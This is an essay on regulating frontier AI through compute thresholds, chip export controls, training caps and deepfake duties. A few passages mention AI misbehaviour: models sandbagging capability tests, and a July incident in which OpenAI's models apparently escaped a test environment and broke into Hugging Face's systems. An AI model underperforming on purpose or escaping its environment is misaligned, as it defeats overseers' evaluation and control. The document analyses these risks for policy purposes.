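Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
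|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects faster growth at the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with around 30 models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts only notable models and does not count separate versions built on the same training run.

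Epoch AI's most recent full list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Only two have estimates above 10^26: Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Both counts must be considerably higher by now, but the number of models overstates a regulator's workload. A dozen organisations made all 33 models, and most of a regulator's work, such as reviewing a safety framework, is done per company.

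The list also shows that the public can't reliably check whether a model crosses a threshold. Many developers no longer publish the size of their models or their training data, so Epoch AI often has to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU threshold. Anyone enforcing these laws will need developers' records or cloud companies' bills.

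A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect that a threshold covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also calls for a moving definition. The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 figure but has no formula for doing so. Under a formula tied to the largest run, a developer could not be sure in advance whether it was covered, because a rival's larger run might raise the threshold, and the largest run might be secret. If the regulator announced a figure once a year, developers would avoid most of that uncertainty.

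### Better algorithms

A fixed threshold also catches less over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it needs 10^26 / r^t. That equals 10^25 when r^t = 10, so:

**t = log 10 / log r**

If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer can reproduce the capability after about 2.1 years without crossing even the EU's threshold.

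The usual historical estimate is that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pre-training. The current rate is probably higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author, Anson Ho, admits that his guess could easily change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, published a still higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

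| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 16-fold | Low end of MIRI's range | 10 months |
| 60-fold | High end of MIRI's range | 7 months |

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. If the compute needed to match a model falls tenfold a year, a developer could have matched Grok 3 with 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP by February 2026, which is below the American threshold. By February 2027, about a month after New York's and Illinois's laws take effect, a developer could match it with 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

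These estimates are uncertain. The MIRI figure comes from a line fitted to the most efficient models of each period, and such lines often rest on few data points. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also found that much of the measured gain depends on scale, because the new methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. That should slow the spread of capabilities to developers with very little compute. It would do less to slow a fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in the compute required, since both are large runs.

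This rate is different from the rate at which AI prices fall, though people often confuse the two. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, but this is the cost to users, which also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices for a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but only about threefold excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Putting 13 into the formula above would give 11 months, but the answer would be meaningless because a FLOP threshold is measured in operations, not dollars.

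Raising the threshold over time makes this problem worse. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the threshold rose at that pace while the compute needed for a capability fell tenfold in a year, a capability that initially required compute equal to the threshold would require only one-fiftieth of the threshold a year later. That is fine if a year of testing has shown the capability to be harmless, but if testing has shown it to be harmful, the law would fail to cover models that have it just as more developers acquired it.

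### Post-training, longer thinking and copying

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning then typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and seldom more than 14%, so counting it seemed not to justify the effort. That advice is now out of date, because developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The EU was right to count total training compute, and so are the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which would add the compute used in any later substantial modification to that of the original run.

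Some operations improve a model more than others, so counting every operation still doesn't solve the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might then perform like an unimproved one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the top of that range exceeds the American threshold.

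Developers can also use more compute when a model runs, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustration in which a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once needs only 10^24 in a model that works this way. Neither the EU's threshold nor the one in the 2023 order counts the compute used when a model runs. This extra compute costs money each time, which discourages crimes that need millions of cheap answers, such as spam, but does little to stop someone who needs one very good answer about a pathogen.

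Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, reduces the compute needed much more directly. Epoch AI notes that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, a developer could reproduce most of the capabilities of a 10^26 FLOP model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DistilBERT was a small language model with modest abilities, so the ratio may not hold for difficult reasoning, but even a copy that took three times as much compute would fall below the EU threshold.

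All four developments mainly help companies catch up. The leading developers use the same methods and put the savings into larger runs, which is why frontier training compute has kept growing. The first model with a dangerous new ability will therefore probably be above the threshold, while many later models with the same ability will be below it. This makes a compute threshold useful for early warning but a poor way to contain an ability once it has spread.

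### The critics and the replies

Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued against compute thresholds on economic grounds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, April 2024). American law regulates banks more strictly as they grow. This distorts their behaviour, but they still want to grow. By contrast, compute is a cost that every AI developer already wants to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball thought lawmakers would face a bad choice. If they kept raising the threshold, it would cover only a few large companies that already tested their models, while smaller ones soon reached the same capabilities unsupervised. If they left it unchanged, it would eventually cover much of the industry.

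Heim and Koessler reply that a developer using a given method can't cut compute without making its model worse, and that finding a better method is progress rather than evasion. That is a fair point about motives, but the regulator misses the model either way. A better reply is that frontier training runs have grown since Ball wrote, which shows that developers value a more capable model above a smaller bill or lighter regulation.

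The dilemma Ball describes is real for any law that relies on compute alone. It is less serious for a law that uses compute to find new capabilities and other rules to deal with them afterwards. Ball would accept reporting requirements at the frontier, so he disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than the title of his essay implies.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputed the link between compute and capability. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer based on her work, points out that better data, fine-tuning and new model designs can all improve performance without necessarily using more compute. It lists small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. The primer also warns that compute thresholds could draw attention away from harms that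 existing models cause. Cohere sells models, so it had an interest in how they are regulated, but that doesn't make its examples wrong.

These examples are weaker evidence than they appear. They compare models by parameter count, but a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than its size suggests. They also compare an older model with a newer one, so they mostly show the same progress in methods that makes any fixed threshold less useful over time. A threshold can work as an early warning as long as the most capable models at any given time are among those that used the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this has consistently been true of frontier language models. GPT-5 is a partial exception, since it improved on GPT-4.5 with less compute.

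Hooker's practical advice holds up better. The primer recommended thresholds that change over time, additional measures of risk and clear rules for counting operations. The European Commission has since issued counting rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned whether computation was the right basis for regulation when he vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which combines the 10^26-operation threshold with a revenue test.

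### How companies could game the alternatives

Tests for dangerous capabilities work better as a second stage, once compute has narrowed the field, than as a replacement for compute. Capabilities are much closer to what lawmakers care about, but a developer may choose tests that make its model look safe, or train the model to fail them while keeping the ability. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Even an honest developer can't prove that an ability is absent by failing to find it. And without a first filter, the law would have to require these tests for every new model, including thousands that nobody suspects of being dangerous. Transformer argues that the cost would ruin many start-ups.

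Some researchers prefer "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gains from better methods. If new methods make training ten times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26. In theory this would keep the threshold from becoming outdated as methods improve. But the multiplier depends on the benchmark used to measure efficiency, so a company could pick a convenient benchmark or train its model to do badly on it. Checking the result might also expose the company's best methods. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now.

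The number of users is a partial guide to how many people a failure could affect. Under the AI Act, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, which is one of several criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model as a systemic risk. But a developer could keep its count low by selling through partners, and people who download open weights may never register with anyone. A user count also can't capture harm a model does before release. OpenAI's models had no public users when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

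Revenue is harder to falsify because accountants already audit it, but it measures how much a company sells. A revenue test alone would cover a supermarket chain that adapted a small model to answer customers' questions, and miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale. A developer could also avoid the test by moving its sales to a separate company, unless the law counts affiliates together.

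Development spending is the closest alternative to training compute, and it has the advantage of including salaries, data and failed experiments. But companies can classify development costs as something else. The same chips can train models and serve customers, so a company near the limit would be tempted to assign as much of their cost as possible to customer service. It could also pay another firm for a finished model and record the payment as a purchase. Auditors can police both practices if the law defines the spending categories carefully.

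### Combining the tests

A company will find it harder to escape several measures at once, because each fails in a different way. The FRONTIER Act uses three measures. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office sets out the tiers, which the bill would measure over the preceding 36 months, with affiliates included.

| Tier | Model trained | Gross revenue | AI development spending |
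|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Above 10^26 operations | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

This answers much of Sacks's complaint. A start-up that spends $100 million on one large training run would have only the lightest duties, however cheap compute becomes. The spending test also selects the companies most likely to reach a new capability first. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Some of that paid for serving customers, but if even a third went to development, Anthropic would at that rate reach the $10 billion mark in less than a year, within the three years the bill allows.

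The bill places a company in a higher tier only if it meets both a spending minimum and a revenue minimum, which makes the rules easier to escape. A laboratory could raise $20 billion from investors, spend it all on research and use the resulting models only internally. If its revenue were below $50 million, it would be in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety framework or hire a verifier, even if its models were the most capable in the world. The revenue test adds little, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. Congress should drop the revenue minimums and keep the spending ones.

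The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising them makes sense if experience shows that large models are safer than people feared. But if the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls below 10^26 within a year or so, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law. The EU avoids this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A similar power in the American bill, with a right of appeal for the developer, would let officials respond to a capable model that used unusually little compute without extending the duties to every start-up that trains a model of the same size.

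## Should the law limit training compute itself?

A compute threshold determines which companies have duties, but leaves them free to train whatever they like. Governments could also restrict the computing itself, by controlling who may buy or rent chips or how much training anyone may do. The United States already restricts chip sales to China. No country caps training, although several groups have drafted treaties that would.

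### Why governments can control chips

Most of what goes into an AI model is hard to restrict. Anyone can copy a published method, and a researcher who moves abroad takes her ideas with her. Chips are easier to restrict because they are physical objects, which a supplier can refuse to sell and an inspector can count.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 58,000 American homes use. The power company would notice, and a site of that size is visible in satellite images.

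Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each dominate a different part of the supply chain for training hardware. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore cut off almost any buyer if they acted together.

These advantages shrink as the number of chips falls. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach three totals of training compute, assuming each H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at half that speed.

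| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips (two servers) | 14 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 chips | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 chips | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

A government could enforce a training limit of 10^26 FLOP by monitoring large data centers. To enforce a limit of 10^24, it would have to find anyone training on a thousand chips within about three weeks, before they passed the limit.

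### Reporting and customer checks

The least restrictive measures only collect information. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for reports on large computing clusters and for cloud companies to check their customers' identities, but the Trump administration revoked it.

Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators tried to write both duties into law with the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). They introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. The bill would have required anyone who owned a data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report its location and owner. A centre with 90,000 of these chips would have been exempt, although it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 26 days. The definition also counted only machines on the same site, so a developer could have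 linked several smaller sites without reporting any.

The bill would have required chip sellers and cloud companies to record a foreign customer's name, internet address, place of use and ultimate owners. It treated any company organised under American law as American, so a foreign developer could have avoided these checks by registering a subsidiary in Delaware. Extending the checks to every large customer would close that gap and burden few people, because hardly anyone rents thousands of chips.

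The defence bill now before Congress would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). At present a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent the same chip in a third country, so a ban on sales alone has limited effect.

Reporting and customer checks are worth having whether or not one supports the stronger tools. They cost little, and no government could enforce a licence or a cap without a list of large clusters.

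### Export controls

American companies need a licence to sell their best AI chips to China, but the government keeps changing which chips it will license. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the Trump administration moved in December 2025 to approve sales of Nvidia's H200. The government still decides H200 sales to China case by case, and it does not allow sales of the newer Blackwell generation.

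Congress is close to writing some of these limits into law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the final text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which incorporates three export control bills. The House could vote on it within days.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. A House committee had approved a two-year ban in January, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The bill would also give Congress a say over other advanced chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the Commerce Department would send proposed licences to Congress, which would have 30 days to block them by joint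 resolution. This power is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution. In 2019 President Trump vetoed all three joint resolutions that Congress passed against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The MATCH Act would push American allies to sell China fewer of the machines that make chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Reuters that Congress had softened the bill. He said it would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy.

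The Chip Security Act deals with chip smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version in June as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips come with a reliable way to check whether anyone has diverted them. Stocktaking visits and "ping-based" location checks would both qualify.

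In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away, and so not in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. The check fails if the smuggler can extract the chip's secret key and answer from another machine.

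The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* recalls the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that encrypted phone calls but gave the American government a way to decrypt them. A researcher found a major flaw in it in 1994. The Center fears that tracking features would create similar weaknesses, and doubts that location checks would work at scale. The comparison is a little unfair, since a location check doesn't let anyone read the customer's data. Huizenga's version of the bill also addresses part of the criticism, because it accepts audits as an alternative and does not direct the department to require new hardware or a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely.

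### Have the controls worked?

Some chips get past the controls. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a federal indictment alleges Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert sensitive AI technology to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. A single case shows very little about how many chips get through.

Chinese developers are also close behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Both compare publicly available models, so they leave out any that companies have not released.

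A short lag does not prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy Blackwell chips freely. Those developers have also had lawful access to weaker chips, and they can learn from American models by distillation. I think chip controls probably slow a rival, but they do not prevent it for long from gaining an ability that someone else has already demonstrated.

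Political support for the controls has also been fragile. Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that removed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the 2025 defence bill. This year's package gained momentum only after lawmakers began to investigate Megaspeed.

### Licences for large training runs

Neither the EU nor the United States requires a licence to train a model. Microsoft proposed one in 2023. Romney's bill would have controlled the release of models, not their training, although it is sometimes grouped with training licence proposals.

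S. 5616 would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to run a government-designed evaluation and submit the results. The evaluation would have measured how much the model increased biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks compared with what a person could do without it. A new office in the Commerce Department could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model and could have prohibited its release if the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. Other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

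The bill defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore have trained a dangerous model and used it internally without any review, and the bill would not have prevented the July escape from OpenAI's test environment. The bill also did not expressly forbid developers from releasing a model during a review, though the Secretary of Commerce could have set timelines by regulation. For open weights, that omission could have defeated the purpose of the review, because a prohibition on day 90 cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

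A true training licence poses a different problem, because officials must decide before the model exists. They can assess the developer's security, its record and the behaviour of its smaller models, but they can't test the model itself. One solution is to grant the licence in stages. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, so a regulator could license a 10^27 FLOP run in ten blocks of 10^26 and require tests on the latest copy before each new block. The developer would lose some time at every stage, but officials would have evidence about the actual model and could stop the run before the developer had spent the whole budget.

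### The main proposals for a cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a fifteen-article international agreement as an example of what governments could adopt (*Summary*, 2026). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24 (*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*). People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

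These numbers are very low. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a 10^24 FLOP run costs about $700,000 and a 10^22 FLOP run about $7,000. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, used 38 times the permitted compute, and the largest known run used about 500 times the permitted compute.

To verify the limit, the coalition would track AI chips and check how their owners were using them. It would monitor any cluster larger than about 16 H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is this low because, as the earlier table shows, a secret group with 16 chips would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while one with 64 chips, a threshold some critics prefer, would need only one year.

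MIRI's agreement would also restrict some AI research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) draws on arms control treaties to design an international inspection body. He acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to distinguish dangerous AI work from benign work, which makes inspection harder than counting missiles.

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, relies more on licences. It aims to prevent human extinction for at least 20 years through coordination between countries, without any one country imposing its will on the rest. National regulators would license developers, and could shut down a training run or permanently revoke a licence. A developer could deploy a model only after making a valid "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough.

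An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti helped to write, is simpler and gives initial figures. It would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following appropriate rules, such as those on information security, risk assessment and outside audits. A run of 10^21 FLOP cost about $700 at 2024 prices, so the treaty would subject a student's project to rules suited to a major company.

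Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, would limit both the training and the running of models. His essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes building much of the enforcement into the hardware. Chips would do only a licensed amount of work before needing new permission, so the authorities could turn a model off by withholding that permission. The hardware could also cap how fast a model runs. "Attested training" would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into a model, so a developer could prove how much compute it had used without handing over the model.

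Aguirre's appendix to Keep the Future Human also counts compute differently. When a developer trains on AI output, the new model's total includes the compute used to generate that output and to train the model that produced it, unless a human has significantly changed the material. A distilled model's total would therefore include that of the larger model it copied. This rule would close a serious loophole in every existing threshold, but it would be hard to apply. Much new text on the web comes from AI, and a developer who collects it seldom knows which model wrote a page or how much a person edited it.

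### Does the argument for a cap hold?

Supporters of a cap argue that danger grows with scale, that developers cannot yet show that their next models will be safe, and that rivals would accept the same limit.

Training compute is a real but imperfect indicator of how dangerous a model is. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, expect more capable models to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed. Since the largest training runs usually produce the most capable models, stopping them would probably delay those abilities. But nobody knows how much compute is too much. Developers have released many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP without a catastrophe, so the case for a limit at that level has to rest on what better methods might soon achieve with the same compute rather than on what such models do today.

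A cap on training compute helps only if the amount needed to build a dangerous system is above the cap and below what developers would otherwise have used. If that amount is low enough, no cap will work. One commenter discussing MIRI's numbers considers the possibility that superintelligence needs only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100. No inspectorate could prevent a training run that small, so the commenter recommends planning for cases in which enforcement is possible. This is sensible, but it means that supporters of a cap cannot promise safety.

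The claim that developers can't yet show safety has much better support. Even in Anthropic's case, where METR accepted that the risk was low, that conclusion rested mainly on the models' limited capability. The best argument for a compute cap is that it would preserve that limit.

Still, a lack of proof justifies delay only if the delay achieves something. Suppose a one-year cap would cost $200 billion in lost benefits and the catastrophe in question would cost $10 trillion. The cap is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points (200 billion ÷ 10 trillion). For human extinction, which has no sensible price, a far smaller reduction would be enough. Either way, the reduction depends on what people do with the year. Learning to check a model's goals would make the next run safer, but if researchers learn nothing, the same danger will be there when the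 cap ends.

The argument is weakest on whether a cap could bind rivals. If Raschka's estimate is right, American developers could lose their lead within months under a cap that bound only them at today's frontier. Chinese developers might slow down once they had nobody to copy, but an American president could hardly rely on that. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's government condemned the three export control bills in July.

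Export controls are a poor guide to whether China would join a treaty, because they treat China as an adversary and leave American companies free to race ahead. A treaty would bind both sides, and neither government gains from an AI system that escapes everyone's control. But the evidence of chip smuggling is relevant to verifying a treaty. A thousand smuggled chips barely weaken an export ban, since a national AI programme needs many times more, but they could exceed a 10^24 FLOP training cap in 23 days. Exceeding a 10^26 FLOP cap would take them six years.

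A low cap on training compute leaves a wider margin for better algorithms, but inspectors would have to find very small clusters, and no existing system can verify such a limit. A high cap is much easier to verify but permits more capable models. On the present evidence, a unilateral American cap would be a mistake, and an internationally agreed cap near 10^26 operations is the only version that inspectors could plausibly enforce soon.

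### Better algorithms and the jump at the end

Even a perfectly enforced cap gets weaker as training methods improve, just as a fixed threshold does. Developers under a 10^24 cap could match the model from the largest known run after 5.7 years if methods improved threefold a year, or after 2.7 years if they improved tenfold. Lowering a cap from 10^26 to 10^24 would therefore delay that match by about four years at the slower rate and two at the faster one.

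A commenter under *On the Gladstone Report* argues that regulators seldom lower a limit once they have set it, so they would have to start with one that seems ridiculously strict, perhaps strict enough to exclude GPT-4. The commenter expects rules based on compute to fail in the medium term, but accepts that they may gain some time.

A cap on training compute should itself slow improvement in training methods, because researchers discover and test many of them in large runs, though nobody knows by how much. MIRI would restrict research to limit the remaining improvement. This follows from its aim, but it extends regulation from machines to what scientists may study. The main practical advantage of regulating compute is that chips are much easier to control than ideas, and a treaty that depends on controlling ideas loses that advantage.

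Lifting a cap creates another danger, a sudden jump in capability. Suppose a cap lasts five years, during which chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year and training methods become three times as efficient each year. The same budget would then buy 7.3 times as much compute, and each operation would achieve 243 times as much. A developer could train a model equivalent to one that would have needed about 1,800 times the compute allowed under the cap, without having tested any models in between.

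That figure is probably too high, since a cap would also reduce investment in chips and slow research. The danger is still a good reason to raise a cap in steps. A regulator might triple the compute it allows every six months, if tests of the previous generation had found nothing alarming. Some developers would press for a single large increase rather than wait, so the treaty should set the schedule from the start.

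### Who would bear the cost?

A cap in one country might move training to another, since developers can use a data centre overseas without moving their staff. The United States could reduce this problem by applying a cap to its companies wherever they train and by attaching conditions to its chip exports. A country such as Britain has no comparable control over the chip supply, so a British cap would mainly drive data centres out of Britain.

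If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, a cap at 10^26 FLOP would block dozens of models by the end of 2028 or make their developers train smaller ones. The public would lose whatever the larger models could have done, but people would keep the models they already have, and companies could still improve the products built on them. Science would lose less than one might expect from the number of models affected, because specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models. Many of those tools would fit under a 10^26 cap, though the larger ones might exceed MIRI's.

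Finally, a cap would give a few officials enormous power. Whoever grants exceptions would decide who may build the most capable technology in the world, and a government that exempted its own army or intelligence service would keep the risk while removing its competitors. *A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators to be independent of politicians, which is hard to imagine in a one-party state and not guaranteed in a democracy. Chips that need regular permission to run would increase officials' power further. An official could use the mechanism meant to stop dangerous models to silence a critic's company, and a hacker who gained control of it could shut down hospitals.

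Congress has so far stayed well away from limiting training compute. Huizenga's chip amendment covers only exported chips. If lawmakers adopt a cap, they should write the number into the statute, apply it to government laboratories as well as companies, let developers appeal to a court, and make the cap expire unless the legislature votes to renew it.

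## Where do the three levels overlap?

Some rules about synthetic media also bind developers and the companies that host models. If a law requires every AI-made picture to carry a hidden mark, only the people who build or run the image generator can add that mark when the picture is created. Neither a victim nor the platform where her picture later appears can stop a generator from producing a fake nude of her. In 2024 campaigners proposed duties for everyone who helps make a deepfake possible, including cloud companies, and the EU has since put part of that idea into law.

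### Duties along the supply chain

ControlAI's plan of January 2024 would make it a crime to create or spread deepfakes, let victims sue, and hold developers and deployers liable unless they had taken reasonable precautions. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a longer report from the same group, also covers the companies that rent out computing power. It argues that a law aimed only at users would never catch up, because a few companies supply the technology and billions of people could use it.

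Developers would have to keep illegal material out of their training data, stop their models from producing sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, and show that users can't easily get round the safeguards. The duty on training data is the most practical, because a developer can search a dataset before training and an inspector can repeat the search. In 2023 Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge image collection used to train Stable Diffusion and other generators, and its publisher voluntarily withdrew it. Removing illegal material from the training data would not fully solve the problem, since a model trained on images of clothed children and adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

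Fraud is much harder to prevent through the design of the model itself. Miotti and Wasil cite satellite navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons. But a chip can measure its own speed, while a voice model can't detect whether the person it imitates has consented. The model would have to refuse to imitate all real voices, even for a patient who is about to lose her own, or somebody else would have to check consent.

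The duty on model providers, who run models for users, is the strongest part of the proposal. A provider sees the request and the uploaded photograph, and can close the account. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* reports that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request of the kind ChatGPT and Gemini refuse. Only 3% of the tools the group audited moderated their output.

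AI Forensics also set up a decoy tool that recorded requests and produced no pictures. Nobody had advertised it for adult use, but in a week it received more than a thousand requests. Nearly three quarters were sexual, and 83% of those, roughly 600, asked it to undress the person in an uploaded photo. Some of these people would look elsewhere if the tool refused, but many had probably just tried the first one they found.

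Volunteers build many of these tools and Hugging Face hosts them, so it is unclear who the provider is. Defenders of open-source software say that blaming the host would make every cloud company responsible for its customers. They are right that a host can't examine every program in advance. But it could automatically test each image editor it offers on its own servers, and most of the popular ones would have failed.

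Miotti and Wasil would go further and have providers keep their models behind an interface they control. They predict that malicious users could then reach deepfake technology only through such interfaces. But models that people had already downloaded would stay in circulation.

Compute providers would have to verify customers' identities, look for people making deepfakes and cut them off. Banks look for money launderers in a similar way, but they can see who pays whom, while a compute provider mostly sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long. If a picture takes ten seconds on one GPU, a deepfake site producing 100,000 pictures a day needs about a dozen GPUs, and a legitimate design studio might use as many. To tell the two apart, the provider would have to inspect its customers' files. Anyone who wants only a few pictures can make them on a gaming computer at home.

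The report's example suggests a narrower duty. In December 2023 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost a supplier after an investigation linked it to possible child sexual abuse material. Miotti and Wasil say the supplier was Amazon, but the news story they cite is about OctoML, which ran models for Civitai on Amazon's machines and dealt more directly with the pictures. A cloud company should have to cut off a nudification site once somebody reports it, but companies that can see the pictures are better placed to search for such sites.

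The proposal would also shift the burden of proof to the company, which "must show" that it took precautions. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the company was careless. The change is fair to a large developer, which holds the records of its safeguards, but harsh on a volunteer with no legal department.

### How watermarks and signed metadata work

Provenance marking depends more than any other content rule on whoever runs the model. Its two main methods fail in different ways.

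A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. An image generator can change the brightness or colour of many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Software with the key can detect the pattern. Since the pattern covers the whole picture, it can survive some cropping and compression.

For text, a common method is to favour certain words. Before the model chooses each word, the key divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the software nudges the model towards green. Ordinary writing contains about as many green words as red ones. For a passage of T words, G of them green, the detector calculates how unusual the count is:

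**z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)**

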